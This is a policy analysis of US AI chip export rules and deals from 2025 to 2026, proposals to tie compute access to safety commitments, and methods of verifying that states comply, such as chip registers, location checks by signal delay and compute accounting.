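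In May 2025 the United States announced partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a CNAS report, describes the Emirati plan as a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal included agreements among companies for more than $80 billion of AI investment between the United States and Saudi Arabia.

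At that rate the Emirates would receive 1.5 million chips in three years, 15 times what the Diffusion Rule would have given a country with a government agreement. This comparison slightly understates what the earlier rule allowed, because validated companies could have brought in many more. But the basis for getting chips had clearly changed. A country with modest means and excellent security could have done well under the Diffusion Rule, but it would have more trouble matching the investment in the United States that both Gulf states agreed to make.

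The two governments also had to accept security conditions. Saudi Arabia gave government-level assurances before it could buy advanced chips. When Egan wrote in July 2025, two months after the announcements, officials were still working out the details of the security measures.

### The global draft of March 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying the Gulf approach to everyone. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a draft that set conditions by the size of an installation:

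- Below 1,000 chips, a buyer could avoid the licence requirement if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
- For up to 200,000, American export officials might also visit the site.
- From 200,000 upwards, officials were considering whether to require the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

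The draft covered virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Germany and Japan would have lost the near-exemption they had under the Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could reduce smuggling to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he also thought the licence requirement was too broad, and said it raised concerns that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security. The investment condition supports that reading, because investing in US data centres does not stop chips from being smuggled out of Europe.

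The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after it appeared on the government's list of rules under review. An American official told Freifeld of Reuters that it had only been a draft. Three days after the withdrawal, the department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Within two weeks, allied buyers had heard both that they might need permission for almost every chip and that the United States was eager to sell to them.

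### Remote access and five more countries

The next rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and its main target was remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can still rent them from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as closing that route. ("Super intelligence" is the department's current term for AI.)

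Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s could rent 700 to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, but not 800. Splitting the 800 between two linked sites would not avoid the threshold, because the rule counts linked sites together.

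Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This gives the United States some leverage over operators whose machines are already running, since those that ignore the rule may not be able to buy more chips. Officials who wanted to share installed compute in an emergency would need similar leverage, although the purpose of this rule is to keep users out.

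The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would leak from these countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The department made the change without first asking for comments.

Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore send 10,000 chips to its data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean company needs one for the same order. There may be a good security reason for the exemption, because American officials can investigate American companies more easily. It also means American companies are likely to own more of the compute in these countries.

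Singapore had reason to expect better treatment, since it signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The bureau's announcement of the new rule is dated the same day.

### Qatar, and what buyers have had to promise

A week later the United States agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The agreement has rules on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and the bureau will monitor compliance. The department links the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership, which it values at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes Qatari investment in the United States.

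| | Diversion and security | Investment | Safety of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Security standards; limits on resale and remote training | No payment; American companies had to keep half their AI computing power at home | No published condition |
| Emirati and Saudi deals, May 2025 | Saudi government assurances; other details still open in July 2025 | Both countries agreed to invest in the United States | No published condition |
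| Draft of March 2026 (withdrawn) | Monitoring, government assurances, site visits | Under consideration for 200,000 chips or more, with security guarantees as the alternative | None reported |
| Interim rule, November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries | None | None |
| Qatar agreement, November 2026 | Physical and remote security; customer checks; monitoring | Part of a separate partnership | None announced |

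The last column contains no real commitments. Under the published terms, a buyer could guard its data centre perfectly and then train a dangerous model there without testing it, reporting accidents or letting outside experts examine it.

The Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety measure. The bureau feared that advanced models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and hoped that slowing the models' spread would give developers time to work out safeguards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that training produces) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily. But the bureau mainly tried to reduce these dangers by controlling where chips and weights went. The interim rule of 2026 abolished the control on weights.

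Licences could probably carry safety conditions too. The United States already asks buyers to screen their customers, and has said it will keep checking Qatar's data centres after delivery. A duty to test models would be a new kind of condition, and American officials would need different skills to check it, but there is already a precedent for duties that continue after delivery.

### Leverage and predictability

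Supporters of conditional licences point out that chips are unusually easy to control, because they are physical and only a few companies can make them. Egan argues that the country that leads in supplying compute to the world will have great influence over the rules for its use. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly said that the world's AI should run "on American rails". A government that badly wants chips may accept security measures it would otherwise refuse.

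Carnegie wanted the United States to ask for more in the Gulf chip deals, including an end to Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries. Some of these conditions would also benefit allies, because a leak of chips from a badly run data centre weakens allies' security as well as America's.

Carnegie was more doubtful about bargaining with dozens of countries at once. The Biden administration took months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government. With a licence requirement for every country and too few officials to process the applications, the United States could cut off exports by accident. Officials might also trade valuable technology for extra soybean sales, or demand so much that buyers turned to Chinese suppliers.

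Some allies can retaliate. Carnegie warns that Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls over chip-making equipment if the United States restricted their access to chips. Chinese manufacturers would then catch up faster, which the controls are supposed to prevent.

Allied governments complain more broadly that they cannot plan. Egan reports that even close partners of the United States have begun calling for AI compute from other sources. A company that started building a data centre in Malaysia in January 2025 would have learned that month that Malaysia faced a cap, which disappeared in May. In March 2026 a worldwide licence requirement seemed possible for about a week, and in November Malaysia became subject to its own licence requirement. These changes took place within 22 months, less time than it usually takes to build a large data centre in the United States.

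This complaint seems stronger than any objection to having conditions at all. States that buy reactor fuel have accepted strict conditions for decades. The Diffusion Rule was unpopular, but it published limits through the end of 2027, and a company could see how to qualify for more. The deals that followed have given a few buyers better terms but are much harder for anyone else to predict.

Unpredictable licensing would hurt an ally most during a supply crisis. Its licence would not give it a place in Nvidia's queue, and American officials who wanted something from it could delay its next licence with little downside for themselves.

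### American buyers first

Some members of Congress want American buyers to have priority. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Congress removed it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

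Three other bills are close to joining this year's defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed such measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
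- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

None of these bills was law as of 4 December, and none, as Faisal describes them, gives American customers first claim on chips. The MATCH Act would also affect allies, because it would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. That would put pressure on the Dutch government, whose help the United States might need in a shortage.

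A version of the American-first idea is already in force, but only for exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which dates from January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. Its conditions protect supply for American customers. An exporter may not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

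The bureau has approved 880,000 chips for China out of about 3.4 million requested, according to data released by a House committee (International Business Times, *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List*, 2026). Approval did not guarantee delivery, as Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s for which it had licences.

These supply conditions refer only to American customers, so a sale to China that delayed a Berlin hospital's order might not break them.

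If the United States applied similar preferences to its allies during a shortage, the effect on them would depend heavily on the details. Suppose a company normally ships 600,000 chips a year to American customers and 400,000 to allies, and a blockade halves its output. Both groups still want as many chips as before.

| Thousand chips a year | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blockade | 600 | 400 |
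| American orders first | 500 | 0 |
| Exports limited to half of American shipments | 333 | 167 |
| The same percentage cut for everyone | 300 | 200 |

If American orders are filled first, the allies lose all their chips and the United States loses a sixth of its own. Under the volume limit, which Washington designed for a rival, the allies would get at least some chips and take fairly close to an equal cut, provided the company shipped as many abroad as the limit allowed. Putting American orders first would be worse for the allies than the table shows if American companies, expecting a long shortage, ordered more than they needed, because output would have to recover further before the allies received any chips.

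## Proposals to trade access to compute for safety commitments

The United States has asked chip buyers for security measures and investment. Several writers want access to compute to depend on how safely a country develops AI. Their main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which might help someone build a biological weapon or act in ways nobody can control. Governments could use access to chips to enforce rules on frontier developers, because frontier models need large numbers of chips and few companies supply them.

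Most of these writers were planning for ordinary trade. Others start from the danger that a country could lose its supply of compute, so they want guaranteed access and say much less about safety.

### Chips for Peace

The best-known proposal borrows its name and its bargain from Atoms for Peace. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States and its democratic allies form a group open to most countries willing to make three commitments:

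1. Safety regulation. Each government ensures that frontier systems developed or used on its territory meet common standards against catastrophe. A model that tests show to have no dangerous capabilities falls outside the agreement.
2. Benefit-sharing. The countries that gain most from AI help the others gain too, for example with cheap access to models, computing time to run them, or cash.
3. Non-proliferation. Members use export controls and security rules to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members.

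Benefit-sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them with laxer rules.

An international body would publish the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, as the IAEA's do. Members would also assess one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

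O'Keefe warns that a member might collect its benefits and then leave. Suppose the group sends a country 20,000 chips and the country stops complying a year later. Exporters can refuse to sell it more, but the chips it already has keep working. If the group had instead provided time on 20,000 chips in another member's data centre, it could end that access the same day. Sharing computing time is therefore safer for the supplier but riskier for the recipient, which is left with nothing if the supplier cuts it off unfairly.

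### Chips only for certified countries

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify countries that regulate frontier AI properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips would refuse to export large quantities of them to any country without a certificate. An excluded country could regain access by coming into compliance.

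To qualify, a government would have to require its AI companies to give notice of their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report on big data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later approve training runs in advance and audit the data centres.

The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so it would leave nearly all chip trade alone. It would need only a few active members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. Governments would start with a register of advanced chips, add audits and security features, and only then refuse sales to uncertified countries.

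*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a variation by Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify countries, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to rationing. It proposes an international council that would decide who may buy which chips, and how many, with national export agencies enforcing the limits. These limits would be ceilings, so a buyer allowed 50,000 chips would have no claim to them if manufacturers had none to sell.

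### Rewards for safer hardware

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, sets out a plan by Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to attach the condition to the chip instead of the country. The plan would amend the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. A company in a country that the United States suspected of leaking chips could buy only 200 H100s a year without a licence, instead of 1,700, unless the chips had certified security features, such as a way to confirm their location or to slow them down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

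Ten companies in such a country could therefore buy 2,000 ordinary chips a year between them, or 17,000 certified ones. Nvidia would have a strong commercial reason to develop the features. The Commerce Department, with other American agencies such as the Defense Department, would judge each chip design, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the design worked. Commerce could withdraw the certificate if people found a way around the protections.

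Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when the department exempted sensitive data from certain export rules if companies encrypted it well enough. The big American cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard.

The exemption for small orders ended with the Diffusion Rule, but governments could apply the same idea to almost any licence. Its weakness as a safety measure is that it deals mainly with smuggling. A certified chip in an approved data centre could still train a dangerous model, unless the chip had a feature that specifically limited large-scale training.

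### A looser coalition of democracies

In a Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much simpler arrangement, a loose network of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together. It would have no formal organisation, and members would not need to agree on every part of AI policy. They could recognise one another's safety tests, adopt common rules for reporting accidents, and do joint safety research.

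The bargain over chips would be an improved version of the Diffusion Rule. The United States would give coalition members better export terms in return for shared standards, for instance on data-centre security. It would negotiate these terms with allies instead of announcing them. The study does not specify who would judge compliance or any penalty for falling short, so a member that neglected the standards would presumably face a dispute with Washington and perhaps worse terms next time.

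This flexibility makes the coalition the easiest of these schemes to start, but it also gives members little to rely on when chips are short. The study proposes no guarantee against a host government cutting off foreign users in a crisis.

### Proposals that start from security of supply

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) warns that a government could pressure another country by withholding the AI that runs its power grid, banks and hospitals. With the International Energy Agency as its model, the article calls for formal agreements among like-minded states that would guarantee access and make a cut-off less likely.

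It also suggests that countries place some of their computing in trusted foreign data centres, under agreements that guarantee continued service. France and the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2025 on a one-gigawatt data centre in France, along with "virtual data embassies" in both countries. Such an arrangement would help a country whose own data centres had been bombed.

The comparison with the oil agency is limited because Just Security does not propose a trigger or a formula for dividing compute. Members of the oil agency can also meet most of their obligations from reserves, which is not possible with compute. The article does not ask for safety commitments in return for access.

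*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft paper from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes a fund modelled on Gavi, the vaccine buyer. Governments, companies and charities would finance the fund, which would buy compute for developing countries. These countries would pay a growing share of the cost as they became richer. The fund could also raise money quickly by selling "compute bonds" backed by donors' long-term pledges.

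Steibel, the institute's director, explained the reasoning at a United Nations forum in 2025. Brazil has 0.2% of the world's computing power by Steibel's figures, and countries that buy together can bargain for better terms, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One group within the alliance would manage the money, another would choose what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. The paper also proposes an ethical framework for how members use the compute, but it does not specify what a member would lose by ignoring it.

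At the same forum, Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI objected that the problem was bigger than unequal access because "everyone needs more". This is a serious difficulty for a fund, because pooled buying can secure a lower price or a firmer contract but can't increase the supply of chips in the short run. COVAX had money from donors in 2021 and still could not get enough vaccine.

### Which proposals would help in a sudden shortage

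| Proposal | Who judges compliance | What a defaulter loses | Use in a sudden shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | International experts and other members | Membership, and with it frontier chips and software | No emergency shares |
| Secure Chips Agreement | International AI Agency | Large imports of advanced chips | No emergency shares |
| Certified chips | US Commerce Department, with other US agencies | The higher limit on unlicensed purchases | None |
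| Carnegie coalition | Not specified | Not specified | More data centres in more places, but no promised supply |
| IEA-type agreements | Not specified | Not specified | Guaranteed access, with no formula |
| Gavi-type fund | The fund's own governing body | Not specified | Slight, unless it had bought in advance |

Only the IEA-type agreements directly address a sudden loss of compute. The proposals with the clearest safety conditions specify whom exporters should refuse, but not how they should divide 100,000 chips among certified countries that together want 300,000.

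A sharing rule could fill this gap by requiring countries to be certified before they can take part. Certified countries would receive a share under a formula, as the oil treaty gives shares to members that have promised to hold reserves. The certification test would have to come from Chips for Peace or the Secure Chips Agreement, and the formula from somewhere else.

### What a promised share could buy

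The argument for tying compute access to safety commitments is that scarcity makes access more valuable. A country that fears being unable to buy chips might let foreign inspectors into its data centres in return for a guaranteed share, which it would have little reason to do if it could buy all the chips it wanted. Belfield makes a related argument that companies might submit to oversight because advanced chips are in short supply.

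Some evidence suggests that buyers will accept conditions. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the Gulf states agreed to security measures, and that in November 2025 the United States let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each. But guarding a data centre also protects its owner's investment, so this doesn't show that a government would accept limits on the models it trains, which nobody has yet tested.

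A promise made in advance is also worth much less than it would be during a shortage. Roughly:

- Yearly value of the promise = chance of a shortage that year × gain from the share in a shortage × chance that the supplier keeps its word.

Suppose a guaranteed share of compute would leave country A $4 billion better off in a severe shortage. A estimates a 5% chance of such a shortage each year and a 50% chance that the supplier would keep its promise. The promise is then worth $100 million a year to A. That might be enough to justify the cost of testing models and admitting inspectors, but it would probably not persuade A to give up an ambition to build its own frontier models.

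Once a shortage has begun, the same promise is worth $2 billion, twenty times as much, so a supplier could demand a great deal for it. But the shortage also makes chips more valuable to the supplier, so it has the most reason to break its promise when A most needs the chips.

The threat of exclusion may also weaken in the worst shortages. Belfield expects an excluded country to fall behind as its chips become outdated, but if a blockade stopped deliveries to everyone, that country would receive no fewer new chips than the others. The threat works best when some chips are still arriving, or when allies are sharing time on installed compute and can withdraw it immediately.

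Another problem is that safety commitments from allies that import chips would not cover most frontier development. The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Chips for Peace would also cover American developers, which is its most valuable feature and probably the hardest to achieve.

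A promised share of compute therefore seems enough to persuade allies to make modest commitments. To persuade them to do more, it would have to come with yearly benefits, such as reliable export licences.

### Safety as a pretext

A supplier could present an ally with a demand unrelated to safety and call it a safety requirement. Allies have reason to worry about this after a year in which Washington repeatedly changed the terms on which they could use American AI.

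In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, according to Brookings. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The order applied to models rather than chips, but a foreign government that depended on American data centres could lose access to computing power with as little warning.

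In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, but couldn't establish whether the department would send it. Under the draft, governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. If the same department issued safety certificates, a country might reasonably wonder whether it could lose its certificate for joining a conflicting initiative.

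The usual reply to this objection is to let someone other than the supplier decide which requests to grant. The IAEA's director general applies published criteria to requests for reactor fuel, and Belfield's proposed agency could do the same for chips. O'Keefe also expects allies to want procedures that restrain the more powerful members. Burga's scheme is more open to the objection because the Commerce Department and other American agencies would make the decisions.

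An independent judge would help, but the United States could accept the judge's finding that a country had passed the safety test and still refuse an export licence over a trade dispute. To prevent this, the agreement would have to list the only grounds for refusal, and Washington would have to give up much of its present discretion.

Some allies may refuse to bargain over their laws. A European Commission spokesperson said in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Yet the EU might pass a fair test more easily than the United States. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, while JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* says that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

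### A rule the largest supplier can ignore

The rule would bind the countries that need compute much more than the United States, which has most of it. If the United States failed the test, the penalty would be exclusion from a supply that consists largely of its own chips and data centres.

Allies could retaliate by withholding lithography machines, memory or materials. Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid, but thinks mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint. That reason seems right for a long dispute, but in a shortage lasting a few months, a ban on exporting new lithography machines would hardly affect what American data centres could do.

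Engineers might eventually move some of the control into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof device that would enforce rules on how a chip is used. Either the chip's owner or a quorum of states could set the rules. If five allies had to approve any change, the United States could not rewrite the rules alone. But it would first have to agree to this arrangement, which would not cover chips without the device. The technology is also not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Belfield's plan and others like it depend on technical checks that do not yet exist to the necessary standard.

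For now, the United States would keep such an agreement only if it thought doing so served its interests. It would gain safer AI development abroad and partners with less reason to seek other suppliers. JOLT Digest says it is not obvious that these benefits are enough, since some recipients might take the technology and contribute nothing.

### Hospitals and defence

Withholding compute as a punishment is easier to defend when it hurts a company training a frontier model. In an emergency, the same decision could stop a power company from balancing its grid or a hospital from reading the scans of patients who had no part in breaking the agreement.

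Allies could avoid much of this harm by making only part of each country's share conditional. Suppose country A is entitled to time on 10,000 chips. It needs 4,000 for hospitals, electricity and emergency services, and receives those whatever its government has done. If it breaks its commitments, it loses the other 6,000.

This protection has a loophole. If A still has 5,000 working chips of its own, it could run its hospitals on the 4,000 borrowed ones and use its own for the training that the agreement forbids. The allies could close the loophole by counting A's own chips first, as the oil formula does with a country's own wells. A's 5,000 chips would cover its essential services, so it would have no unconditional claim unless it lost too many to run them.

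Defence is harder to deal with. O'Keefe notes that governments may resist regulating their own AI projects more than private ones, and armed forces are unlikely to welcome inspectors. Allies would also hesitate to weaken the army of a country they might have to fight alongside. A threat to withhold military computing from an ally is therefore not very credible, and a sharing rule should probably leave it out.

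### China and other suppliers

If the conditions are too demanding, countries may get their AI elsewhere. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica. Chinese companies also offer powerful models that anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers, informal channels and providers that nobody oversees. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in about eight months.

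Belfield's answer in 2024 was that smuggling was small and rival chip industries were years away. China's production still supports the second point. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1% to 4% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2025, and expect 1% to 2% in 2026. A country that left an allied scheme during a shortage could download a Chinese model but would struggle to find enough Chinese chips to run it for a whole economy.

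Allies could also build more of their own supply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could train competitive models by pooling their compute. A related article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, cites Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, and five planned European sites with more than 100,000 each by 2027. That timetable now looks optimistic, since the European Commission did not open its tender for the large sites until July 2026.

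These machines would help in a shortage because they would already be running on allied soil, but they would not end dependence on American chips. Even Japan's Noetra project, one of the more ambitious attempts at independence, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

So excluded countries would have poor alternatives in the first year of a crisis and better ones later. Conditions that seem unfair would speed up their search for alternatives. Soliman argues that clear conditions would have the opposite effect, because settled security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. Gomes thinks subsidised computing in a monitored data centre would keep more users under supervision, but argues for a more open approach, in which models circulate widely and safeguards in the chips monitor how people run them.

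### Conditions set before a crisis and during one

Most of these objections are much stronger when a supplier invents the condition in the middle of a shortage. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

When allies agree on conditions in advance, each government can decide whether access to compute during a shortage is worth the safety commitments. A government that refuses has time to buy more chips or find other partners. One that accepts can pass the necessary laws and, as with reactor fuel, let inspectors in before it needs help.

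During a shortage, a government may agree to any safety commitment to get the compute it needs to keep its hospitals running. It is then likely to abandon the commitment when supply recovers. Other allies would also learn to distrust the supplier.

A sharing agreement could therefore forbid new conditions while a shortage lasts. If a blockade began in June, a country that held a certificate in May would keep its share, and the supplier could not add a demand for investment in July. A country that had lost its certificate before the blockade could regain it by correcting the fault under the existing terms.

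Freezing the conditions completely would be unwise, because AI changes quickly. Belfield's plan relies on frontier models needing enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that the plan would lose much of its purpose if better methods ended that need. Allies would have to revise the conditions regularly in normal times. They would also need a narrow emergency power, so that if a country used borrowed machines to train a model that turned out to be dangerous, the host could stop that training run without cutting off the rest of the country's share.

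## Checking whether a state keeps its commitments

An ally that shares its compute in return for safety commitments needs to know whether the recipient is keeping them. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so others can count them fairly well. It is harder to find out what the chips are used for, and harder still to judge whether an AI system trained on them is safe.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the ways one government could check another's AI work. It focuses on rivals such as the United States and China, and assumes that a well-funded state might be trying to cheat. It finds that most methods need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Allies can give one another's inspectors that access more easily than rivals can.

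The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Condition | Checks available now | Still in development | How sure others can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Sales records, inspections, cameras | Secure location checks by signal delay | Fairly sure, for large sites |
| Who uses them | Customer identity checks | Operating licences built into chips | Moderately sure |
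| Size of training runs | Operators' records, power meters | Re-running samples of work, limits on network links | Moderately sure, with access |
| Use for the stated purpose | Host's records, staff interviews | Sealed computing that can resist a state | Not very sure |
| Security against theft | Audits, trial break-ins | Models that only approved chips can run | Sure of the precautions, less sure that they worked |
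| Safety of the AI system | Tests, outside reviewers | Tests that a model cannot game | Least sure |

### Counting the chips

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip. It could work in four steps:

1. The factory enters each chip when it finishes packaging it.
2. The seller adds the buyer's name, and the buyer adds the data centre.
3. The owner reports every move, resale and breakdown.
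4. Inspectors compare the register with the chips they find in the building.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include such a register. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips because so few companies make them.

Chips sold before the register began are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's work, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings housing only about 15% of them. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China, and some 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments also have customs, tax and electricity records, so they could probably find many more.

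If a sharing rule counts a state's own chips toward its entitlement, the state gains by underreporting them. If country A has 20,000 chips and an entitlement of 30,000, it has an allocation right to 10,000 more. If it leaves 5,000 of its chips off the register, it can claim 15,000.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips in one data centre and 100 of them are missing. An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only ten chips are missing, the chance falls to about 26%, but ten chips hardly matter. Inspectors can then install cameras to check that the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin such inspections immediately.

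The main weakness in checking is undeclared sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look much like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that small hidden sites will be the first thing to defeat an agreement on dangerous AI, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Such sites matter less when allies are dividing scarce supply, because a hidden room of 500 chips would barely change a country's entitlement.

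### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the measured time covers the journey in both directions. So:

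- Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server over fibre in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip 5,000 kilometres away would need at least 50 milliseconds. Radio signals are faster, so a cautious inspector would allow 600 kilometres. Using several servers narrows the search to the area where the circles around them overlap.

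Congestion or slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A slow reply therefore proves little, but a fast one is good evidence that the chip is near the server, as long as the key is still inside the chip. If someone has extracted the key, a machine near the server could answer for a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem, and think chips probably need better tamper protection before governments can rely on the method.

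The results are also imprecise. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty, so the method could not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Some owners like this imprecision because they can confirm the country without revealing the address.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the bills close to being added to the American defence bill, would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, company statements and location signals to track exported AI chips.

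The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about what he says. However, Nvidia already offers a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and this tool could indicate which country the chips are in.

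The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require basic measures, up from 180 days in the original, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). More advanced measures might not be compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than unannounced ones. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip. Faisal reported on 4 December that the final text of the defence bill could appear within days, so these details may change.

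The bill's main limitation for a sharing agreement is that it covers only chips sent abroad. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and US allies would learn nothing about those machines under the bill. The allies would need a separate right to inspect them.

### Customers and training runs

A data-centre operator can check its customers much as a bank does, using company records, payment details and the identities of the people who log in. This works today, but it fails when a customer is acting for someone else.

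To find out how much training a data centre has done, inspectors can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did and for how long. Inspectors verify as much of this as they can, then ask whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden training run:

- Unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours.

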